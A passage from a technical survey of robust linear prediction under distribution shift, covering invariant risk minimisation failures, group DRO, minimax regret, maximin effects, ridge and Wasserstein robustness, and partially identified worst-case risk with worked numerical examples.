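For this to hold at two values of $c_e$, the terms with $c_e$ must match on their own, so either $b_2 = 0$ or $b_1 = 1/(2a)$. The first option gives zero and the stable predictor $(0.8, 0)$. The second gives

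$$b_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad b_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.331.$$

These two extra solutions satisfy the condition for every $c_e$, so adding environments of the same kind can't remove them. IRMv1 then returns the solution with the lowest training risk.

| Predictor | Risk, $\beta = 0.2$ | Risk, $\beta = 0.25$ | Risk, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS (0.69, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
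| IRMv1 limit (0.63, 0.33) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Stable (0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

IRMv1 gives the unstable predictor $X_2$ more weight than OLS does. Its reliance on $X_2$ increases steadily with $\gamma$. When the link between $X_2$ and $Y$ reverses, IRMv1 does worse than OLS. More training environments help only if they bring the average flip probability to between about 0.29 and 0.71.

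The penalty does not detect the problem because it measures only the overall slope between outcomes and predictions. When $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, the IRMv1 limit predicts 0.29, but the average outcome is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. When both predictors equal 1, the predictions are slightly too high, which balances these errors. The full IRM constraint, with an unrestricted $w$, would compare the average outcome at each predicted value and find the stable predictor.

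This doesn't contradict Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, since flipping a sign isn't the same as adding independent noise. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, so $X_1$ must have the wrong sign less than about 15% of the time. With 25% flips, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment on coloured digits, IRMv1 finds the stable predictor. The failure thus occurs when the stable predictor is strong, which many analysts would regard as the easy case.

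A binary outcome isn't essential. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, solved a linear regression with one stable predictor, one spurious predictor and two environments. The two ellipses met at four points, and one of the unstable ones had a lower training risk than the stable predictor. Huh and Baidya explain the failure by rewriting the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b^\top X^e)\,Y^e\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(b^\top X^e)^2\big].$$

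Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the equation doesn't force anything to stay constant. They propose requiring the left side to be the same in all environments. This condition is linear, and it removes all spurious variables if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the spurious variables' expected products with $Y$ vary enough. But it assumes that the stable variables' expected products with $Y$ never change. In Arjovsky and colleagues' first example, $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y] = \sigma^2$ changes, so the condition holds only if $b_1 = -2b_2$, which excludes the stable coefficients $(1, 0)$. Among the predictors that meet the condition, the zero predictor has the lowest risk.

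Even with its full constraint, IRM can select the wrong predictor when several stable ones exist. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both stable, but no stable predictor uses both variables. The first has a risk of 0.94 in every environment. The second has a risk of $0.94 + 0.18\,\theta_e$, where a higher $\theta_e$ means that $X_2$ varies less. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, although its risk can rise to almost 1 in other environments.

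Finite samples cause a separate problem. With three environments and two coefficients, there are more equations than unknowns, and small sampling errors leave zero as the only exact solution. Kamath and colleagues took a case that IRMv1 otherwise solves and imitated such errors by changing the flip probabilities by at most 0.005. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty then returned zero. The penalty therefore has to stay finite and can grow only as the sample does. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

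### Tests on simulated data

Arjovsky and colleagues extended their first example to ten causes and ten effects, with three environments of 1,000 cases each. IRMv1 recovered the coefficients more accurately than either pooled fitting or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the simulation, often by orders of magnitude. IRMv1 can therefore find stable coefficients in the kind of problem that motivated it, but accurate coefficients don't necessarily mean a lower risk in a new environment.

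Three of the same researchers helped to design a harder set of tests, published in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). The tests are one regression problem and two classification problems, each in a plain version and a version in which a random rotation mixes the predictors. Each problem has five stable and five spurious variables, and three environments with 10,000 cases each. For the test data, the researchers shuffled the spurious variables across cases, which destroys their link to the outcome. The table gives the mean squared errors for the plain regression problem. The last column shows a fit trained on data in which the spurious variables were also shuffled, so it learned not to use them.

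| Environment | Pooled fit | IRMv1 | Trained on shuffled variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least noisy | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| Noisiest | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 removed most of the avoidable error, and the rotation made hardly any difference. A method that penalises differences between the environments' gradients did worse than the pooled fit, with errors of 4.47, 18.46 and 29.48. This is plausible because the noise in the outcome varied between environments and carried over into the variables the outcome affects, so the gradients differed even at the causal coefficients.

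On the classification problems, IRMv1 did no better than the pooled fit. Both had error rates between 40% and 50%, although zero error was possible. But in one of these problems, IRMv1 came close to the best possible result once there were about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This agrees with the bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

### Modelling the environment instead of removing it

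If the environment affects the outcome directly, for example because hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, there may be no stable predictor. In this case, Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, prefer to give each environment its own random intercept and average over the intercepts when predicting for a new environment. They aim for low average error over new environments rather than low worst-case risk.

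They simulated a continuous outcome with

$$c = e + \varepsilon_c, \qquad s = \alpha e + \varepsilon_s, \qquad Y = c + \alpha e + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $e$ is a normal variable with one value per environment, and the predictors are $c$ and $s$. There were 50 training and 50 test environments with 1,000 cases each. Their measure of error compares the whole predicted distribution with the true one. Its lowest possible value is

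$$\frac12\log\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha^2V}{\sigma_Y^2}\Big), \qquad V = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma_s^2}\Big)^{-1},$$

which is 0.14 if $\alpha$ and all variances are 1. The random-intercept model almost reached the optimum for every $\alpha$. The pooled fit, V-REx and especially IRM fell further behind as $\alpha$ grew. The random-intercept model also had the lowest error when the environment changed the slope of $c$ as well as the intercept.

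It would be wrong to conclude from this that random intercepts beat OLS in linear regression. With $n$ cases per environment, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and intercept variance $\tau^2$, the linear random-intercept fit is the same as anchor regression with

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}.$$

This is below 1, so the fit gives differences between environments less weight than OLS does. With 1,000 cases per environment, that weight is almost zero. If $\alpha$ and all variances are 1, the fit's coefficients approach $(1, 0)$ and its average squared error in new environments is 2. The coefficients of pooled OLS over many environments approach $(4/3, 1/3)$, and its error is 1.33, the lowest possible, because $c$ and $s$ contain information about $e$.

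The advantage in the simulation must therefore come from something else. All methods used small neural networks, and the error measure also depends on the variance that a model assigns to its predictions. The comparison also provides little evidence about strong penalties, because the tuned strength was only 0.01 for both IRM and V-REx, from a range of 0.001 to 100.

The real-data results are for binary outcomes. Slavutsky and Blei predicted the activity of molecules in four laboratory tests, with groups of structurally similar molecules as environments. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy in all four tests, between 77% and 91%. IRM beat the pooled fit in three tests, once by less than half a percentage point, and V-REx beat the pooled fit in two. Differences between repeated runs were often larger than these gaps.

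*Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that estimates which training environments a new case most resembles and gives their predictions more weight. The model predicted sepsis in intensive-care patients from a held-out group of units with an area under the ROC curve of 0.740, compared with 0.724 for IRM, 0.697 for V-REx and 0.692 for the pooled fit. All the methods detected colorectal cancer from gut bacteria with an accuracy between 57% and 59%. But the average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.69 for the pooled fit, 0.90 for V-REx and 0.85 for the new model.

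## Worst case over observed groups or over a ball around the data

Anchor regression and DRIG protect against larger versions of the shifts in the training data, which helps only if new shifts resemble the old ones. An analyst who doubts that they will can instead protect against the worst case among the training environments, or among all distributions close to the training data, regardless of the direction in which they differ from it.

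### The worst training environment

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk among the training environments:

$$\min_b \max_e R_e(b).$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) derives this objective from a set of possible environments that contains every mixture of the training ones. If a mixture takes a share $q_e$ of its cases from environment $e$, its risk is $\sum_e q_e R_e(b)$. This weighted average can't exceed the largest $R_e(b)$, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single environment.

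The group DRO solution is OLS on one of these mixtures, so every environment has a weight between 0 and 1, and the fit can't extrapolate as DRIG's does. With one unshifted and one shifted environment, the shifted one has the higher risk for every $b$, so group DRO reduces to OLS on the shifted environment, which corresponds to $\gamma = 2$ on the earlier scale.

In the gene example, group DRO offers no more protection than pooled OLS. The batches shift $X$ by 1 in opposite directions, so each coefficient has the same risk in both batches, and group DRO returns the pooled OLS coefficient of 1.67.

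Group DRO also needs enough data to tell the environments' risks apart. With more predictors than cases, a linear model can usually fit all environments perfectly, so the largest training risk is zero even if the model predicts new data poorly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports the same problem in large neural networks, where a low training loss in the worst group leads to a low loss on new data only with sufficient regularisation.

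### Noise, regret and explained variance

Some environments have a high risk for every predictor because their outcomes are noisy. Group DRO concentrates on these environments, although no choice of coefficients can remove the noise. One remedy is to subtract a benchmark $c_e$ from each risk:

$$\min_b \max_e \big[R_e(b) - c_e\big].$$

With $c_e = 0$ this is group DRO. If $c_e$ is the lowest risk any linear predictor can reach in environment $e$, the bracket is called the regret. If $c_e = \mathbb{E}[(Y^e)^2]$, the risk of always predicting zero, the bracket is minus the explained variance (for outcomes with mean zero). The solution then maximises the smallest explained variance. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) calls its coefficients maximin effects.

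These objectives can give very different coefficients. Suppose three hospitals of equal size record one predictor with mean 0 and variance 1. Its coefficient is 1 in hospitals A and B and 3 in hospital C. The noise variance is 1 in A and B and 6 in C.

| Method | Coefficient | Risk in A and B | Risk in C | Largest regret | Smallest explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OLS | 1.67 | 1.44 | 7.78 | 1.78 | 0.56 |
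| Group DRO | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximin effects | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Group DRO fits hospital C exactly and gives no weight to the other two, where its predictions are much worse than always predicting zero. If C had the same noise variance as A and B, the group DRO coefficient would be 2, the same as under the regret objective. Each extra unit of noise variance in C raises the fitted coefficient by 0.25 until it reaches 3, although the noise contains no information about the true coefficient.

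*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an even simpler example. The number to predict is always 0.1 in one environment and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The only permitted predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Predicting 0.3 has a largest risk of 0.29 across the two environments, and predicting 0.6 has a largest risk of 0.26, so group DRO chooses 0.6. This choice has a regret of 0.21 in the first environment, whereas predicting 0.3 has a regret of at most 0.03 in either environment.

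Minimizing the largest regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second, as group DRO does. But suppose a third predictor has risks of 0 and 1. With all three available, the first predictor has a regret of 0.5 in both environments, and the second predictor's largest regret is slightly higher. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects the first predictor, even though its risk is only slightly lower than the second's in the first environment and much higher in the second environment.

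However, regret has a statistical advantage for squared error. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the largest regret of the fitted predictor approaches its best value at the rate $1/n$ if the new distributions reweight the training data by a bounded factor and the set of predictors is convex, as it is for linear regression. They also show that the worst-case risk of group DRO can't in general approach its best value faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

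Pooled OLS depends on how many cases each kind of group contributes. In simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the largest regret of pooled OLS rose substantially as one kind of group became more common in the training data. The three robust methods tested were less sensitive to the mix of groups.

### What maximin effects keep

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the predictors have the same second-moment matrix $G$ in every group and that only the coefficients $b_g$ differ. For a mixture with weights $q_g$ and average coefficients $b_q = \sum_g q_g b_g$, the explained variance of $b$ is

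$$2\,b^\top G\, b_q - b^\top G\, b.$$

It is largest at $b = b_q$, where it equals $b_q^\top G\, b_q$. The worst mixture makes this value as small as possible. The maximin effects are therefore the point in the convex hull of the groups' coefficients that is closest to zero, as measured by $b^\top G\, b$.

If the hull contains zero, all the maximin effects are zero, because no coefficients can guarantee a positive explained variance in every group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat this as a warning that a standard regression may be misleading. Adding a group either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero. In the hospital example, a fourth hospital with a coefficient of 7 would leave the maximin effect at 1 but move the minimax-regret coefficient from 2 to 4. A fourth hospital with a coefficient of $-1$ would reduce the maximin effect to zero.

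In one of their examples, two independent standard normal predictors have coefficients $(1, \eta)$, where $\eta$ varies uniformly between $-4$ and $6$. Pooled OLS gives $(1,1)$ and the maximin effects are $(1, 0)$. The maximin effects explain a variance of 1 for every $\eta$. Pooled OLS explains $2\eta$, which averages 2 but ranges from $-8$ to 12. OLS is better when $\eta$ exceeds 0.5, which happens in 55% of cases, but in the other cases it can do far worse than predicting zero.

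Meinshausen and Bühlmann also forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the previous five minutes of returns on twelve financial instruments. They had more than half a million training cases for only 60 coefficients, so sampling error should have been small. Pooled OLS predicted well only at the start of the training period, and it did much worse on the later test data. The maximin effects, computed from three consecutive blocks of training data, performed more evenly than OLS over the training period and better on the test data. This is a single time series divided arbitrarily into blocks, but it illustrates that OLS can predict poorly when coefficients change, even with a large sample.

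Maximin effects are simple to compute when the groups are known. The procedure, which *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) calls magging, fits each group separately and then finds the weighted average of the fits that is closest to zero. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) extend it in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* to the case where the distribution of the predictors also changes. They measure the distance from zero using the predictors from the new environment, where the outcomes may still be unknown.

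The extension also lets the analyst rule out implausible mixtures. If at least 40% of the new environment's mixture must come from hospital C, the maximin coefficient rises from 1 to $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.8$. When the objective is explained variance, the weights still come from a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Wang and colleagues show that the regret version becomes NP-hard when the restrictions can form any convex set, while the weights of the squared-error version still depend on the noise in each environment.

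### Ridge regression as protection against measurement error

All these methods need environment labels. When the data have none, one can prepare for small changes in every direction. Suppose a new environment measures each predictor with an independent error, so that the analyst sees $X + \Delta$ instead of $X$. If $\Delta$ has mean zero, variance $\rho$ in each predictor and no relation to $X$ or $Y$, the cross terms vanish from the expected squared error:

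$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b^\top(X + \Delta))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] + \rho\,\lVert b\rVert_2^2.$$

This is the objective of ridge regression, whose solution is $(G + \rho I)^{-1}Z$. Ridge regression therefore gives the best linear predictor for an environment where the predictors have become noisier by $\rho$. By the identity between penalties and worst-case risks, it also minimises the largest risk over all environments whose second-moment matrix is at most that of the training data with $\rho$ added to each predictor's mean square.

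The stable coefficients for such shifts are all zero, because $\Delta$ changes the recorded predictor but not the outcome. If a new environment changes a real cause of the outcome, the outcome changes too, and ridge regression can move the coefficients the wrong way. Suppose the hidden gene lowers $Y$ in the gene example, so that $Y = X - H + \varepsilon_Y$. The causal coefficient is still 1, but pooled OLS gives 0.67. Anchor regression moves the coefficient towards 1, while ridge regression with $\rho = 1$ lowers it to 0.5. A shift of size $t$ in $X$ adds $0.25\,t^2$ to the risk for ridge regression, compared with $0.11\,t^2$ for OLS. In the original example, where confounding makes the OLS coefficient too large, a moderate ridge penalty would help.

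### The Wasserstein ball

A more general approach is to allow every distribution within a certain distance of the data. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the smallest root mean square distance by which one has to move cases to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that only the predictors can move, by any amount and in any direction, and let $\hat R(b)$ be the average squared error on the training data $\hat P$. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved a result that, for a ball of radius $\delta$, reads

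$$\max_{W_2(Q,\hat P)\,\le\,\delta} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - b^\top X)^2\big] = \Big(\sqrt{\hat R(b)} + \delta\,\lVert b\rVert_*\Big)^2.$$

Here $\lVert b\rVert_*$ is the largest change in the prediction that a move of length 1 can cause. For Euclidean length, $\lVert b\rVert_*$ is the Euclidean norm of $b$. If length means the largest change in any single predictor, $\lVert b\rVert_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and minimising the worst case gives the square-root lasso. The result requires squared error and linear predictions but makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data. If the outcome can move as well, the penalty becomes the norm of $(-b, 1)$.

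Moving a case by $\Delta_i$ changes its prediction error by at most $\lVert b\rVert_*\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the new root mean squared error can't exceed $\sqrt{\hat R(b)} + \delta\lVert b\rVert_*$. Moving every case in the worst direction, by a distance proportional to its current error, reaches this bound.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends the analysis to other orders. Below order 2 the worst-case risk is infinite, because moving a few cases very far increases the squared error faster than it uses up the movement budget. At infinite order, each predictor vector can move by at most $\delta$, as in adversarial training. For orders between these limits, the worst case still has the form of adversarial training, but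 the cases share one budget, which is divided unevenly among them.

With Euclidean length, the solutions are ridge fits whose penalty depends on the data. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty corresponds to a smaller set of distributions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, show that the worst-case risk is exactly $\hat R(b) + \rho\lVert b\rVert_2^2$ if the moves have a mean squared length of at most $\rho$ and average to zero for each case. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits El Ghaoui and Lebret with an early link between ridge regression and robustness, from 1997, in which the perturbations act on the data matrix.

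A ball large enough to contain realistic shifts can make the fit useless. In the gene example, the Euclidean version sets the coefficient to zero once $\delta$ reaches 1.44. If $X$ shifts by 2, the zero coefficient has a risk of 15, compared with 5 for OLS. The ball contains distributions in which $X$ changes but $Y$ does not, and no intervention on $X$ would produce them in this example.

Analysts often choose much smaller balls to protect against sampling error. Blanchet and colleagues choose the radius so that the true coefficients remain plausible at a given confidence level. For the square-root lasso with $d$ predictors and $n$ cases, their radius is of order $\sqrt{\log d / n}$. The error bounds of Stefansson and colleagues also concern predictions for the training cases under one fixed set of true coefficients, and require a radius that doesn't depend on the noise level. As $n$ grows,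 a radius of this kind shrinks to zero and the fit approaches pooled OLS, even though the difference between two hospitals doesn't shrink when both collect more data.

### What it costs to penalise every direction

The ridge penalty is the same in every direction, but the resulting shrinkage isn't. In a direction where the predictors have variance $\mu$, ridge regression multiplies the OLS coefficient by

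$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \rho},$$

as Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, set out. With $\rho = 1$, the coefficient keeps 91% of its size if the variance is 10, half if it is 1 and 9% if it is 0.1. The factor depends on how much a direction varies in the training data, but not on how much it shifts between environments. If the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, all coefficients shrink by the same factor.

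This is wasteful if only a few directions shift. Suppose $p$ uncorrelated predictors with variance 1 all have the coefficient 1, and a faulty sensor in a new hospital adds noise with variance 4 to one of them. OLS then has an excess risk of 4. Penalising only that predictor can reduce this to 0.8. Even the best ridge penalty for this shift leaves an excess risk of

$$\frac{4p}{p + 4},$$

which is 1.33 for 2 predictors, 2.86 for 10 and 3.85 for 100. Every useful coefficient has to shrink in order to protect against a single bad sensor, so the best compromise with many predictors is to shrink very little.

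An analyst who knows the vulnerable directions can correct this. Li and colleagues measure distance with a weight matrix $Q$, so that the data can move farther in some directions than in others. The resulting penalty, $\rho\, b^\top Q^{-1} b$, is strongest in the directions where the data can move farthest. With penalties based on observed shifts, the analyst instead estimates these directions from the environments, along with a stable point other than zero.

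Equal penalties have the advantage of leaving no direction unprotected, as Rajput (2026) points out in *The Matching Principle*. Rajput proves that, in a linear model, a penalty that misses a direction can leave an error there however strong the penalty is. Any penalty that covers all the relevant directions drives the error to zero as its strength grows, and an equal penalty differs from an ideally matched one only by a constant factor. But error here means only how much the predictions move when the inputs shift. A model with all coefficients at zero has no such error, so the theorem doesn't show that a strong equal penalty predicts well.

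### The best ridge penalty under shift, including negative ones

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that the ridge penalty with the lowest risk in the new environment often does not grow with the shift. They study large samples in which the number of predictors $p$ is a fixed multiple of the number of cases $n$.

If only the predictors' distribution changes and the true coefficients are random, with no preferred direction, the best penalty is

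$$\frac{p}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\alpha^2$ the expected sum of the squared coefficients. The new environment doesn't appear in the formula, so one can choose the penalty on the training distribution as usual. In this setting, ridge regression helps because it reduces sampling error, and covariate shift gives no reason to strengthen it.

For fixed coefficients under covariate shift, the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer predictors than cases. It can be negative when there are more predictors than cases, because the fit then shrinks the coefficients even without a penalty. Suppose there are 150 uncorrelated predictors and 100 cases without noise. Many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the shortest one recovers on average only two thirds of each true coefficient. If the predictors in the new environment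 vary more than average in the direction of the true coefficients, this shrinkage causes large prediction errors, and a negative penalty partly reverses it. With noise, the predictors must vary even more in that direction for a negative penalty to help, because it also amplifies sampling error.

When the coefficients themselves change, a negative penalty can be best even with plenty of data. Take one predictor with variance 1 whose coefficient is 1 in training and 2 in the new environment. With penalty $\rho$, the ridge coefficient is $1/(1+\rho)$, which equals 2 when $\rho = -0.5$. If the new coefficient is 0.5, the best penalty is $+1$. A positive penalty therefore helps if the predictors' relation to the outcome weakens and hurts if it strengthens. Patil and colleagues prove a version of this when there are many predictors and little noise. For uncorrelated predictors of equal variance,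 a negative penalty is best if the new coefficients are larger than the old ones along the direction of the old ones.

Patil and colleagues also trained ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and $-0.48$ without the twos, threes and fours. These penalties are the best in hindsight, and they leave open how to choose one from training data. With fewer predictors than cases, the penalty has to stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' sample second-moment matrix, or the objective has no minimum.

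Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, finds a similar pattern when some outcomes from the new environment are available. The method fits ridge regression to the old data, then refits on the new data with a penalty on the distance from the old coefficients. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and outnumber the cases. The ridge penalty in the first fit that works best for the new environment is then stronger than the one that works best for the old environment if the new coefficients are smaller along the direction of the old ones, and weaker if they are larger.

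*Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) shows that more training data can increase ridge regression's error in the new environment if the coefficients change a lot. In the one-predictor example, a model with no data predicts zero and has a lower error than a perfectly trained one if the new coefficient is below half the old one. Patil and colleagues prove that, even under arbitrary shifts, the risk never rises with more data if the penalty is ideal for the new environment. The two results are compatible because the ideal penalty can grow to offset the misleading data.

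Other results support pooled ridge regression when only the predictors shift. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) shows that with random coefficients, an optimally tuned fit to the pooled data always beats a combination of fits tuned separately on each cluster. According to *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024), ridge regression with more predictors than cases keeps its usual error rate under covariate shift if a few leading directions continue to dominate the predictors' variation.

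Even without any shift, a single penalty can be too restrictive. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) compares ridge regression with methods that can shrink each direction by a different function of its variance. Ridge regression can match the best of them only if the true coefficients are spread over the directions in proportion to how common each level of variance is. Negative penalties don't remove this limitation. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) gives an example in which the smallest eigenvalue limits how negative the penalty can be, so the penalty can't undo enough of the shrinkage. A modified form of gradient descent, stopped early, reaches a much lower risk in the same example.

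## Shifts in directions the training data never showed

Anchor regression and DRIG learn from the differences between training environments. In a direction where the environments do not differ, the methods cannot identify a stable coefficient and rely on the association in the training data. If a new environment shifts in such a direction, the training data do not determine even the worst-case risk of a given set of coefficients, because several causal models fit the data equally well but imply different errors after the shift.

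### A second predictor that never shifted

Suppose that the outcome has two predictors and two hidden confounders:

$$X_1 = A + H_1, \qquad X_2 = B + H_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + H_1 + (2-\beta_2)H_2 + \varepsilon.$$

$H_1$, $H_2$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The training environments shift $X_1$ through $A$, which has a mean square of 1 on average, but $B$ is zero in all of them. $X_2$ is then equal to $H_2$, and the last equation becomes

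$$Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + H_1 + \varepsilon$$

for every value of $\beta_2$. The training distributions therefore contain no information about $\beta_2$, however many cases or environments of this kind one collects.

As in the earlier example with two directions, the fitted coefficients are $(2,2)$ without a shift, $(1.5,2)$ for pooled OLS and $(1.2,2)$ for a penalty of $\gamma=4$. All three fits give $X_2$ a coefficient of 2, which adds $(2-\beta_2)^2t^2$ to the risk if a new environment sets $B=t$. If $X_2$ is a drug dose whose effect on the outcome fully accounts for their association, $\beta_2$ is 2 and the shift adds nothing. If $X_2$ only reflects the hidden severity of a disease, $\beta_2$ is 0 and a shift of $t=2$ adds 16.

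A quantity is partially identified if the training distributions narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one. Here they identify the causal coefficient of $X_1$ but not that of $X_2$, so the risk after a shift in $X_2$ is only partially identified. The risk after a shift in $X_1$ alone is fully identified, because it does not depend on $\beta_2$. The guarantee for anchor regression covers only shifts like this one, for which the risk is fully identified.

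Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study more generally when training data determine the coefficients or function with the lowest worst-case risk. They show that a model like the one above can also represent some predictors that are effects of the outcome. For example, a direct shift in a symptom is equivalent to a shift in a predictor that shares a hidden cause with the outcome. They also prove that generalizing to values outside the training range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relation between predictors and outcome. Linear regression can extrapolate to larger shifts in $X_1$ because it makes such an assumption, but linearity does not identify $\beta_2$.

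### The best guarantee still available

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do in this situation. Their model is

$$X^e = A^e + \eta, \qquad Y^e = \beta^\top X^e + \xi,$$

where the shift $A^e$ is independent of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$. The noise has the same distribution in every environment, but $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. No environment may act on the outcome or on a hidden confounder. One training environment is unshifted, although any environment can serve as the reference if the analyst measures shifts relative to it.

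As with the causal Dantzig, the differences between the environments' expected products determine only $\beta_S$, the part of $\beta$ in the directions in which some training environment shifted. Any vector $\alpha$ orthogonal to these directions can be added to $\beta_S$ and the result is still consistent with the training data, because a change in the covariance between $\eta$ and $\xi$ can compensate.

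The next step is to split the possible shifts in the new environment into seen and unseen directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[A^{\text{new}}A^{\text{new}\top}] \preceq \gamma\,G_D + \gamma'\,UU^\top.$$

As before, $G_D$ is the average training shift in the predictors. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along which the predictors did not shift during training but may shift now. The number $\gamma'$ limits the mean square of the new shift in these directions.

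Some limit on $\beta$ is also necessary, since otherwise the worst-case risk is infinite for every predictor. Kostin and colleagues assume that $\lVert\beta\rVert_2 \le C$, so the unidentified part has a length of at most $m = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta_S\rVert_2^2}$. They then take the worst case twice, over all permitted shifts and over all values of $\beta$ that fit the training data. The result is

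$$W(b) = R_0(b) + \gamma\,(b-\beta_S)^\top G_D\,(b-\beta_S) + \gamma'\big(m + \lVert U^\top b\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

The first two terms are the penalised risk from anchor regression or DRIG. The third is the added risk from not knowing the remaining coefficients. The minimum of $W(b)$ over all $b$ is the minimax quantity, the lowest worst-case risk that any linear predictor can guarantee from these training distributions.

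### Why OLS and anchor regression fall behind

The third term comes from the unseen shift, which for a known $\beta$ adds at most $\gamma'\lVert U^\top(\beta - b)\rVert_2^2$ to the risk. For the least favourable $\beta$, the unidentified part has length $m$ and points in the opposite direction to $U^\top b$, so the distance between the two is $m + \lVert U^\top b\rVert_2$.

Nothing in the objectives of OLS and anchor regression depends on $\gamma'$. Their coefficients in the unseen directions therefore stay at some fixed length $u = \lVert U^\top b\rVert_2$, and their worst-case risk rises at the rate $(m+u)^2$ per unit of $\gamma'$. A predictor with coefficients of zero in these directions has the rate $m^2$. For large unseen shifts, the disadvantage of OLS and anchor regression thus grows at the rate

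$$(m+u)^2 - m^2 = 2mu + u^2$$

per unit of $\gamma'$, or with the square of the size of the shift. No predictor can avoid the rate $m^2$, because the outcome itself may move by an unknown amount when the predictors shift.

In the two-predictor example, let $C = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so that $m = 2$ and $\beta_2$ can lie anywhere between $-2$ and 2. The coefficient of $X_2$ that minimises $W$ is

$$b_2 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{2 - \gamma' m}{1+\gamma'}\Big).$$

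The table shows the worst-case excess risk if $X_1$ may also shift by up to four times its average training shift.

| $\gamma'$ | Pooled OLS (1.5, 2) | Anchor regression, $\gamma=4$ (1.2, 2) | Minimax fit (1.2, $b_2$) | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.80 | 4.00 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 17.25 | 16.80 | 8.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 65.25 | 64.80 | 20.80 | 0 |

Anchor regression is nearly optimal for small unseen shifts, since its disadvantage at first grows only with $\gamma'^2$. From $\gamma' = 1$ onwards, the disadvantage grows by 12 per unit. The difference between anchor regression and pooled OLS stays at 0.45, so it soon becomes irrelevant.

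Correlated predictors can make anchor regression worse than OLS. Suppose the unshifted predictors have a correlation of 0.5, with the same unshifted fit of $(2,2)$ and the same stable coefficient of 1 for $X_1$. Pooled OLS then gives $(1.43, 2.29)$, and an unlimited anchor penalty gives $(1, 2.5)$. The penalty lowers the coefficient of $X_1$, and the coefficient of $X_2$ rises because $X_2$ can partly replace $X_1$ as a predictor. With $m=2$, the rate of growth is 18.4 for OLS and 20.3 for anchor regression. If the correlation were negative, the penalty would lower both coefficients.

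### Computing the estimator

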